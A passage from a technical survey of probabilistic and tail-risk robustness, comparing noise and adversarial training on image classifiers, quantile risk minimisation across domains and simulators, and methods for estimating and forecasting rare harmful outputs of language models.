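| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 82.3% | 94.9% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 33.5% | 0.0% | 78.6% | 92.6% | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 46.5% | 44.0% | 97.0% | 98.2% | 160 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 49.5% | 46.3% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 30 |
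| TRADES | 83.3% | 53.2% | 49.0% | 96.3% | 98.2% | 25 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 74.0% | 54.1% | 48.4% | 95.2% | 97.9% | 36 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 48.4% | 44.8% | 96.5% | 98.1% | 27 |

Every adversarial method has a ProbAcc(0.01) of about 98%, three points above noise training and more than five above CVaR. Both gaps are much larger for noise of radius 0.1. *PRBench* concludes that probabilistic robustness generally comes "for free" with adversarial training, and suggests that there may be little practical need for separate methods.

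### Which images count

The two noise columns include only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, while the attack columns include all test images. A network can therefore score well under noise even if it classifies only the easy images correctly. Adversarial logit pairing beats noise training by three points on ProbAcc(0.01), but it misclassifies 26% of clean images, compared with 6% for noise training.

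Multiplying a noise score by the clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that are classified correctly both with and without noise. *PRBench* does not publish these products, so the figures for all images from here on are calculated from its tables.

| Training method | ProbAcc(0.01), all images | Noise of radius 0.1, all images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.2% | 58.5% |
| Uniform noise | 89.4% | 77.5% |
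| CVaR | 83.2% | 70.7% |
| AT-PR | 84.8% | 83.8% |
| PGD | 82.2% | 81.0% |
| TRADES | 81.9% | 80.3% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 72.4% | 70.4% |
| KL-PGD | 85.9% | 84.5% |

Noise augmentation is clearly best for noise of the size used in training, where PGD training is three points worse than standard training. PGD training and most of the other adversarial methods do better only at the larger radius.

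The products slightly understate ProbAcc as Robey and colleagues define it, because they leave out images that the network misclassifies without noise but classifies correctly under nearly all noise. The effect seems small, since PGD training has 82.2% here and Robey and colleagues measured 82.3% directly for their own PGD-trained network. Standard training differs much more, with 85.2% here and 79.2% in Robey and colleagues' 2022 paper, so comparisons within each paper are more reliable than comparisons between them.

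*PRBench* describes the inclusion of misclassified images in the 2022 code as a possible inconsistency and corrects it. It rightly notes that a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer under noise is not robust in any useful sense, but the 2022 definition doesn't reward such a network. ProbAcc checks each answer against the correct label, so an image that the network always gets wrong counts as a failure. *PRBench* also quotes an earlier paper's view that the robustness of a misclassified image "should be 0". Scoring these images as zero keeps them in the denominator, and the average is then the product in the table above.

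The conditional score is useful because it measures how often noise makes a correct prediction wrong. Someone who already has a network and wants to know how far to trust its correct answers in bad weather might prefer this score. But it is misleading by itself for choosing between training methods, because their clean accuracies differ by up to 21 points.

The same problem affects the combined ranking in *PRBench*, which averages seven measures and places adversarial methods first. Two of the seven are conditional noise scores, one is accuracy under PGD, and only one is clean accuracy.

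### Transformers reverse the result at the larger radius

The advantage of PGD training at radius 0.1 does not carry over to the transformer networks in *PRBench*. These are five pre-trained image models of increasing size, which the benchmark then trained on CIFAR-10. Counting all images gives:

| Network | ProbAcc(0.01): standard | Noise | PGD | Radius 0.1: standard | Noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
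| DeiT-Tiny | 88.5% | 91.6% | 76.4% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 75.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 92.2% | 93.5% | 84.7% | 86.3% | 89.5% | 84.2% |
| ViT-Small | 89.1% | 90.4% | 81.1% | 85.3% | 87.2% | 81.1% |
| ViT-Base | 93.0% | 94.8% | 86.0% | 86.1% | 90.7% | 85.5% |
| ViT-Large | 94.9% | 96.0% | 86.5% | 90.7% | 92.7% | 86.3% |

Noise training is best in every row at both radii, and even standard training beats PGD training, though its smallest lead, 0.6 points for ViT-Base, is too small to mean much. Under standard training, the transformers lose far fewer correct predictions to noise than the residual network does, so adversarial training has less room to improve them. PGD training still lowers their clean accuracy by 10 to 18 points, which is about the same as the drop for the residual network or larger.

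PGD training still has the highest conditional score in every row. For ViT-Large at radius 0.1, it scores 98.3%, compared with 94.6% for noise training.

### Uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise

*PRBench* also tested whether the shape of the noise matters, using uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, all confined to the same box. It trained a network on each kind and tested every network on all three. It reports that PGD training has the highest score under every distribution. Here are some of the conditional scores for the residual network:

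| Training method | Clean | Uniform, radius 0.1 | Gaussian, radius 0.08 | Gaussian, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 61.7% | 61.9% | 44.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 82.3% | 82.5% | 67.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 92.1% | 92.2% | 83.4% |
| Laplace noise | 93.6% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 82.1% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 96.6% | 96.7% | 94.5% |

At the same radius, Gaussian noise does much more damage than uniform noise. But the effects of Gaussian noise of radius 0.08 and uniform noise of radius 0.1 differ by at most a quarter of a point for all five networks. The damage seems to depend on the strength of the noise and hardly at all on its shape.

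We would expect this when the noise is independent across pixels. The shift towards a nearly flat boundary is then a sum of thousands of small contributions, which is close to normal whatever the shape of each contribution, so only the variance matters. Uniform noise of radius $r$ has a standard deviation of $0.58\,r$. *PRBench* does not give the settings of its Gaussian, but the scores fit one with standard deviation $r$ whose values are clipped to the box. Clipping reduces the standard deviation to $0.72\,r$, about 1.24 times that of uniform noise, and the two matching columns differ in radius by a factor of 1.25.

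Training on Gaussian noise is then roughly the same as training on uniform noise that is 25% stronger. It lowers clean accuracy by 0.9 points and raises the score under uniform noise of radius 0.1 from 82.3% to 92.1%. Over all images, the Gaussian-trained network scores 86.0% at that radius, five points more than the PGD-trained network. Adversarial training therefore seemed necessary for the residual network under strong noise mostly because the training noise was too weak. At radius 0.12, the largest that *PRBench* tested, Gaussian training and PGD training both score just under 80%.

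### Noise that a network has learned to make harmful

Real disturbances such as fog or a smear on a lens affect neighbouring pixels together, so they do not average out in this way. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* roughly tests how much this matters by training a small network to produce harmful noise. The network outputs a mixture of several Gaussians over a coarse pattern, smoothly enlarges the pattern to the size of the image and keeps the change to every pixel within the box, here with $\epsilon=16/255$. Because neighbouring pixels change together, this noise has far fewer independent directions than noise drawn independently for each pixel, which brings it closer to an attack, as with an attacker who controls a random subspace.

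The scores below are shares of clean accuracy, for an 18-layer residual network:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | Uniform noise | Learned noise | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.7% | 97.2% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 72.4% | 99.8% | 95.6% | 51.5% |

After PGD training, the score under uniform noise is so close to 100% that it can hardly distinguish one network from another, but the score under learned noise still can. The choice of noise also changes which network scores higher across all images. Standard training leads by 85% to 72% under uniform noise, while PGD training leads by 69% to 67% under learned noise. The ranking under learned noise varies with the dataset. PGD training leads by 44% to 37% on CIFAR-100 but trails by 19% to 30% on TinyImageNet, where its clean accuracy is only 21%.

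The learned noise is meant to be the worst distribution of its kind, but the search does not always find that distribution. The standard network's score fell to 64.9% when the noise could depend only on the image's label, but was 76.3% when the noise could depend on both the label and the image, with the same number of Gaussians. Letting the noise depend on the image as well should never make the worst distribution less harmful, so the second search must have failed to find it. The noise is also trained separately against each network, so the scores of two networks are not measured under the same noise.

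### A CVaR network that resists only some attacks

In *PRBench*, the CVaR-trained residual network has an accuracy of 41.8% under 10-step PGD and 33.5% under 20-step PGD, but 0.0% under both AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack. A network is adversarially robust on an image only if every attack fails, so this one has no adversarial robustness.

The drop between 10 and 20 steps already showed that the search was still finding new errors when it stopped. With PGD training, by comparison, accuracy falls from 50.9% to 49.5%, and then to 46.3% under AutoAttack.

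Researchers call this gradient masking. The errors still exist, but the gradient of the loss doesn't lead the search to them. *PRBench* does not investigate the cause, but extreme confidence in the network's predictions is a plausible one, given that the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeds. When a network is extremely confident, cross-entropy, which PGD maximises, becomes almost flat around an image. The Carlini–Wagner attack also follows gradients, but it maximises the difference between the highest wrong score and the correct label's score, and this difference still changes at a normal rate.

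The 2022 network had 0.7% accuracy under PGD and 93.8% clean accuracy, compared with 89.9% clean accuracy for the *PRBench* network. Different values of $\rho$ could explain the differences in both measures. *PRBench* uses 20 draws per image, as Robey and colleagues did, but does not state its $\rho$. Other groups that ran the method with $\rho$ between 0.1 and 0.5 got clean accuracies of 88% to 91%, close to the *PRBench* figure. The 2022 network looks more like *PRBench*'s noise-trained network, which has 94.2% clean accuracy and almost no accuracy under PGD. We would expect this if Robey and colleagues had selected a $\rho$ above 1.

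If that is right, nobody has yet shown that emphasising the tail with CVaR helps on CIFAR-10. In *PRBench*, CVaR training is worse than plain noise training on ProbAcc whether or not we count misclassified images. But 20 draws are too few to estimate a small tail well, so the results are better evidence about this training algorithm than about CVaR as an objective.

### AT-PR: training on the widest region of errors

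The methods that sample random noise do little against attacks, as Zhao points out. He proposed keeping the min-max form of adversarial training but changing what the inner search looks for. Instead of the perturbation with the highest loss, it should find the one with the largest surrounding region of errors:

$$\max_{\delta,\,k}\ k\quad\text{such that the network is wrong everywhere within distance } k \text{ of } x+\delta.$$

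Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, turned this into a training method, AT-PR. For each image it works as follows:

1. Run PGD from several random starting points, with varying step sizes and numbers of steps, and collect the adversarial examples it finds.
2. From each of these, search for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The distance to that point is the example's $k$.
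3. Train on the adversarial example with the largest $k$.

Suppose perturbations lie between $-1$ and $1$, and a network fails in two regions. Its loss is 20 between 0.20 and 0.24, and 5 between 0.5 and 0.9. Adversarial training would ideally select the first region because its loss is higher. AT-PR computes $k=0.02$ for the middle of the first region and $k=0.2$ for the middle of the second, so it selects the second. Under uniform noise, repairing the second region removes ten times as many failures as repairing the first.

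PGD tends to stop somewhere inside a region rather than at its centre, so the measured $k$ may be too small. The search can also miss a region. If a single run has a 10% chance of ending in the widest region, five runs find it 41% of the time and ten runs 65% of the time. The original settings use ten runs, and *PRBench* uses five.

In high dimensions, a region's width no longer indicates its probability, because random noise practically never lands even in a region half as wide as the perturbation box. If the boundary is nearly flat, the point with the most room around it is also the point farthest behind the boundary, which is the point a worst-case search is meant to find. AT-PR should then behave much like ordinary adversarial training.

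The results fit this expectation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report from 38 trained networks that AT-PR improves probabilistic robustness more than worst-case adversarial training, and more consistently across inputs. In *PRBench*, the difference in the conditional score is tiny, with a ProbAcc(0.01) of 98.2% for AT-PR and 98.0% for PGD training. The two methods also have similar gaps between training and test performance. AT-PR's clearest benefit is that its clean accuracy is 2.5 points higher. This accounts for nearly all of its 2.7-point lead when ProbAcc(0.01) is measured over all images. AT-PR does 2.3 points worse against AutoAttack.

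On the residual network, KL-PGD does slightly better than AT-PR on clean accuracy, under AutoAttack and on both all-image scores, and it takes a sixth of the time. *PRBench* introduced KL-PGD only to separate the effect of the search from the effect of the training loss.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir added their weighting, which reduces the influence of the most extreme samples, to ordinary PGD training, and this small change improved probabilistic robustness there too.

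### What the training costs

A noise-trained network takes no longer to train than a standard one, since drawing random numbers takes almost no time. Both take 3 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10 in *PRBench*, or five minutes for the full 100 passes. Ten-step PGD training takes 50 minutes, which is consistent with its ten additional gradient computations per image. The ratio is similar for the largest transformer, which takes 82 seconds per pass with noise training and 950 with PGD training.

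CVaR training takes 61 seconds, twice as long as PGD training, contrary to Robey and colleagues' description of it as the method that needs less computation. That is enough time for about one forward and one backward pass for each of the 20 draws, so *PRBench* probably used fewer than ten rounds of threshold updates, unless the hardware processed the draws unusually efficiently in parallel.

AT-PR takes 160 seconds, or almost four and a half hours in total. Five PGD searches would account for about 150 of those seconds, so the boundary searches add relatively little.

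The claim in *PRBench* holds fairly well for someone who wants adversarial robustness anyway, because PGD training also makes correct predictions very stable under noise, with no further training time or loss of clean accuracy. But PGD training has large drawbacks for someone who cares only about noise. On the residual network, it takes ten times as long as uniform-noise training, and clean accuracy is ten points lower.

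A one-step attack may give the same stability with less computation, though not on every dataset. Robey and colleagues also tested FGSM training, which moves every pixel once in the direction that raises the loss. On CIFAR-10, its ProbAcc(0.01) was 82.9%, slightly above the 82.3% of ten-step PGD training. On SVHN, it was 74.9%, well below PGD's 83.8%.

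## The same operators over domains, simulators and prompts

An experimenter can choose the distribution of pixel noise and easily draw more samples from it. The experimenter can do neither when the disturbance is a new hospital, and can often do only one when it is a heavier robot or an unusual question to a chatbot. The same operators still apply, but it is harder to define the population that the tail fraction $\rho$ refers to and to tell whether the training data contain any of the tail.

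### Domains: a quantile from a few camera traps

A domain is a source of data with its own conditions, such as one hospital or one camera. In iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, each domain is a camera trap. The classifier trains on 243 cameras, is tested on 48, and has to recognise 182 kinds of animal.

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat all these cameras as draws from one unknown distribution $\mathbb Q$. If $R_e(f)$ is the average loss of classifier $f$ in domain $e$, their objective is

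$$\min_f\ \rho\text{-}\operatorname{ess\,sup}_{e\sim\mathbb Q}R_e(f).$$

(They label it by $\alpha=1-\rho$.) Here the mean over images is taken first and then the quantile over cameras, which reverses the order used for pixel noise. A low value means the average loss is acceptable on all but a share $\rho$ of cameras, but the classifier may still fail on individual photographs from any camera.

With ten training domains and $\rho=0.05$, the sample quantile is simply the highest of the ten risks, which gives no idea how bad an eleventh domain might be. The training algorithm, Empirical Quantile Risk Minimization (EQRM), therefore smooths the risks:

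1. Compute the average loss $R_i$ in each of $m$ domains.
2. Centre a normal curve on each $R_i$, with width $h=(4/3m)^{1/5}\,\hat\sigma$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the $m$ risks.
3. Find the value that the average of these curves exceeds with probability $\rho$.
4. Take a gradient step on the network's weights to lower that value.

Suppose a classifier's risks in four domains are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Then $h\approx0.21$, and the estimated quantile at $\rho=0.01$ is about 1.17. A second classifier with a risk of 0.9 in all four domains has no spread, so its estimate is 0.9. EQRM therefore selects the second classifier, even though it does worse in every training domain. The true quantile is monotone, so it could not produce this ranking. The choice can still be sensible, because a large spread among known domains suggests that risk may be high in unknown ones, but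 how much the spread raises the estimate depends on the assumed normal tail.

As $\rho$ goes to zero, the spread dominates. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the result then has equal risk in all training domains, provided that some classifier can achieve this. In a linear model, under further conditions, it is the predictor that uses only the causes of the outcome. Their example has a cause $X_1$, an outcome $Y$ equal to $X_1$ plus noise of variance 2, and an effect $X_2$ equal to $Y$ plus noise whose size varies between domains. Where that second noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best predictor uses both variables and has a risk of ⅔. The same predictor's risk rises above 2 wherever the standard deviation exceeds 2, while predicting from $X_1$ alone has a risk of 2 everywhere. (If the noise in $Y$ also varied between domains, even the causal predictor would have unequal risks, and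 the method could not be relied on to find it.)

They also tested this on coloured digits. In the two training domains, a red digit has an 80% or 90% chance of belonging to the first of two classes, but in the test domain the chance is only 10%. The digit's shape gives the right class 75% of the time in all three. Ordinary training reached 27.9% test accuracy. EQRM reached 71.4% when it started from an ordinarily trained network, close to the 72.1% of a network given only grey digits. But with two training domains, the candidates for $\rho$ ran from $e^{-100}$ down to $e^{-1000}$. At such values $\rho$ works as a penalty weight on the spread, no longer as a tolerated share of domains. They also used data from the test domain to choose the settings, as is usual for this benchmark.

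### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem for EQRM covers every classifier in a class at once. With high probability, the true quantile at a slightly looser tolerance is at most the estimated quantile plus a small error. The error shrinks as the number of examples per domain grows, and the loosening shrinks as the number of domains grows. The theorem does not restrict how domains may differ, but training and test domains must be independent draws from the same distribution. The version for smoothed risks also assumes a bounded loss and a smooth distribution of risks.

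Eastwood and colleagues concede that independence is rare in practice, since hospitals share funders and suppliers. They suggest choosing 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data and deploying to all US hospitals. The training hospitals would then be drawn from a real distribution, but the worst 1% of the sample would be a single hospital.

The bound also needs far more domains than most datasets have. Its failure probability includes the term $8\,\mathcal N e^{-m\varepsilon^2/64}$, where $\varepsilon$ is part of the loosening and $\mathcal N\ge1$ measures how many different risk distributions the class can produce. Even with $\mathcal N=1$, reducing this term to 5% takes about $325/\varepsilon^2$ domains, or 32,000 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. With 243 cameras, $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that a tight bound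 requires many domains and rely on experiments instead.

The table gives the distribution of risks over the 48 test cameras. GroupDRO is an earlier method that concentrates on the worst training domains.

| Training method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| GroupDRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.29 | 5.54 |
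| EQRM, $\rho=0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, $\rho=0.1$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $\rho=0.01$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

As intended, training at $\rho=0.1$ gives the lowest 90% quantile and training at $\rho=0.01$ gives the lowest 99% quantile. But all three EQRM networks also have a lower mean than the ordinary network, even though ordinary training is the method meant to minimise the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the test cameras may be too few or unrepresentative. Another possible reason is that EQRM started from the finished ordinary network and trained it further.

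Each update used 32 photographs from eight cameras, presumably four from each. The estimated spread therefore mixes real differences between cameras with random variation in which photographs were sampled. The test set also has only 48 cameras, and a random sample of that size has a 62% chance of including none of the worst 1%.

A second dataset, OGB-MolPCBA, has 44,930 training domains, but each contains only a few molecules (the test domains average 3.6). A quantile over domains is then close to a quantile over single examples, which emphasises hard examples rather than bad conditions. EQRM at $\rho=0.01$ cut the highest test risk from 16.0 to 7.2, while the mean rose from 0.051 to 0.053. The published figures for the other baselines on this dataset cannot be right. One baseline has a reported mean of 0.055 and median of 0.32, but non-negative risks with that median have a mean of at least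 0.16.

### Simulators: training a robot on the worst tenth

A control policy is a function that chooses a robot's actions from its current state. Training one on a real robot takes many trials and can damage the machine, so engineers often train in a simulator, whose physics never quite match the real robot's. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) varies the simulator's physical settings and maximises the average return (the total reward in a run) over the worst share $\rho$ of settings. This is CVaR with the sign reversed, because low returns are the bad ones.

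Their main test is a simulated one-legged hopper with three motors. Four settings vary, each following a normal distribution cut off at fixed limits:

| Setting | Mean | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso mass | 6.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 to 9.0 |
| Ground friction | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Joint damping | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| Joint inertia | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The designers based these numbers on their beliefs, not on measurements. In each iteration, the algorithm draws 240 combinations of settings, runs the policy once in each, and improves the policy using only the runs with the lowest returns (24 runs at $\rho=0.1$). Because each combination gets a single run, a low return may reflect bad luck within the run rather than a difficult simulator. The algorithm therefore optimises the tail over runs, whereas the stated objective averages over luck within each simulator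 before taking the tail.

Starting with a small $\rho$ made learning unstable because the policy learned mainly from failures before it had found any successful way to move. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained on all runs for the first 100 iterations and on only the worst share for the next 100. They also had to subtract a predicted return from each run's return, because without this the CVaR gradient is biased, and performance fell quickly.

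They then tested the policies on a grid of settings. The last row is for a policy trained in one simulator with every setting at its mean.

| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| All runs ($\rho=1$) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
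| One simulator | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |

Compared with average-case training, training on the worst 10% lowers the mean return by 5% and more than doubles the 10th percentile. A return above 2,500 roughly means the hopper keeps moving without falling. By that standard, the policy trained on the worst 10% stays up in at least 90% of cases, while the average-case policy falls in more than a quarter. Most of the gain in mean return comes from varying the simulator at all. The 5th percentile improves much less, so the worst failures remain.

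CVaR succeeds more clearly here than in any of the CIFAR-10 results, probably because 240 draws cover four settings well and leave 24 runs in the tail. The more recent *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a gradient for the quantile itself, based on a learned estimate of the return distribution from each state.

The weak point is the assumed distribution. When Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6 during training, the policy still coped with a broad range of masses, but a narrower one than when the mass had varied. After each run on the target robot, their method gives more weight to settings that fit the observed motion, which can correct a bad assumption. Starting from a distribution far from the truth, the method exceeded a return of 2,500 after five runs and found a good policy after 11, whereas training from scratch on the target would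 have taken more than 20,000. The target was a simulated hopper, so the experiment does not show that the method works on a physical robot.

### Language models: how often one prompt goes wrong

A language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. If the loss is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the mean loss over responses is the probability of harm for that prompt. The essential supremum is useless here because a model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text positive probability, which makes the essential supremum 1 for any prompt that has a harmful answer.

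A harmful answer can matter even when its probability is small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, so testing only one response per request would miss the difference between the two models.

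Ten thousand responses per request are too expensive for routine testing. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They shift the model's internal activations in a direction that makes harmful answers more common, sample from this altered model, and weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to produce it:

$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(y_i)}\,\mathbf 1\{y_i\text{ is harmful}\}.$$

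If half of the altered model's responses are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimated probability of a harmful response from the original model is $0.5/5{,}000=10^{-4}$. Angell and colleagues report usable estimates of that size from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful response. Their method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It depends on the altered model producing the same kinds of harm as the original, since the sample will probably miss any harm that the altered model rarely produces.

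In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model rather than an altered one. They repeatedly shift sampling effort towards partly written responses that seem likely to turn harmful.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

A developer also needs to know about prompts nobody has tried yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability of harm for each prompt in a small test set, then forecast the level $Q(n)$ that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. This is the quantile loss over prompts at $\rho=1/n$, where $\rho$ is too small for the quantile to be measured directly on the test set.

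The forecasting method converts each prompt's harm probability $p$ to a score $-\log(-\log p)$ and assumes that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share above a score falls linearly with the score. It fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to rarer prompts. If one prompt in $n$ has a harm probability above $p_n$, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log p_n$ by the same factor. For example, if one prompt in 100 has a harm probability above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has one above 1%, the factor is ⅔, and the forecast is 4.6% for one in 10,000 and 13% for one in 100,000.

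Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, so their risk figures are out of date. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A language model wrote the prompts, and the test and deployment prompts came from the same distribution.

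Real prompts are harder to forecast. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used toxic prompts from real conversations and measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They show that this happens when the tail is heavier than the straight line assumes, or when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test set of a million has a 99% chance of containing none, while ten billion deployment prompts contain about a hundred. If scores on common prompts reveal little about the rare ones, no forecasting method can make up for the missing prompts.

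Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error. A prompt contributes to the update only if this lowers the risk on that prompt, which discourages the model from becoming more dangerous in order to be more predictable. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, and the worst-case risk fell about as much as when they minimised risk directly. On the toxic prompts, the typical improvement was a factor of 3.3.

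Better estimates for individual prompts should also improve the forecasts, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes. But Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change a prompt's probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be of little use for predicting the probability for another.

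### Training on the worst responses

Other work trains on the tail. Developers commonly fine-tune a language model to maximise the average reward-model score of its responses, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so very good responses can offset rare bad ones. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the average score with the mean score over the worst share $\rho$ of responses to each prompt. The average over prompts stays outside this tail mean, as the average over images did.

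In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes $\rho$ as an input, so the user can change $\rho$ later. A second network predicts the CVaR threshold from the prompt and $\rho$, which avoids a separate series of threshold updates for each prompt.

The table gives results for a very small model with 70 million parameters. Each column averages the scores of the stated share of worst responses, and higher is better.

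| Training | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Positive reviews, worst 20% | Positive reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable $\rho$ | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training on a smaller tail clearly improves results for the worst 20% on both tasks. It worsens results on the broader measure only for film reviews, where the goal is positive sentiment. The adjustable model does about as well as the best fixed one in every column.

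Some of these figures cannot be exact. The model trained on the worst 90% has an average review score of 0.69 over its worst 60% of responses and 0.89 over its worst 80%. The responses between those two cutoffs would then have to average $(0.8\cdot0.89-0.6\cdot0.69)/0.2=1.49$, but the score is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The standard deviations for reviews are about 0.25, so the small differences on that task mean little. The harmlessness gap for the worst 20% is much larger than its reported spread of about 0.2.

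The smallest tail in these experiments is 10%, which is far larger than a tail of harmful responses with a probability of $10^{-4}$. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, such responses make up only a thousandth of the worst 10%, and most batches will not contain one. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this with the training counterpart of importance sampling, which samples low-reward responses more often so that rare failures produce more updates.

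### Whose distribution, and how much of its tail

The next table compares how many draws each method can expect to see from the tail it is meant to control or forecast.

| Setting | Distribution | Draws | Expected draws in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image noise, $\rho=0.01$ | Assumed | 20 per image and update | 0.2 |
| Camera traps, $\rho=0.01$ | Real | 243 in total, 8 per update | 2.4 in total, 0.08 per update |
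| Hopper, $\rho=0.1$ | Assumed | 240 per update | 24 |
| Responses to one prompt, harm probability $10^{-4}$ | Real | 10,000 | 1 |
| Riskiest of 90,000 prompts | Synthetic | 900 | 0.01 |

Only the hopper case has many samples in its tail, and the designers invented the distribution they come from. More simulated runs would give a more precise estimate of that tail but would not make it more like the real robot's. In the camera case, adding cameras would make the estimated tail both more precise and more realistic, but each camera needs a site, equipment and labelled photographs.

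A model's responses to a fixed prompt are the most favourable case in principle. Users will face the same distribution of responses as long as the sampling settings match, and anyone who runs the model can draw from it without limit. The only difficulty is the number of samples needed, which importance sampling reduces. The distribution of prompts, however, changes as users find new uses for a model and attackers adjust their requests to what it refuses. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts during deployment as new prompts come in.
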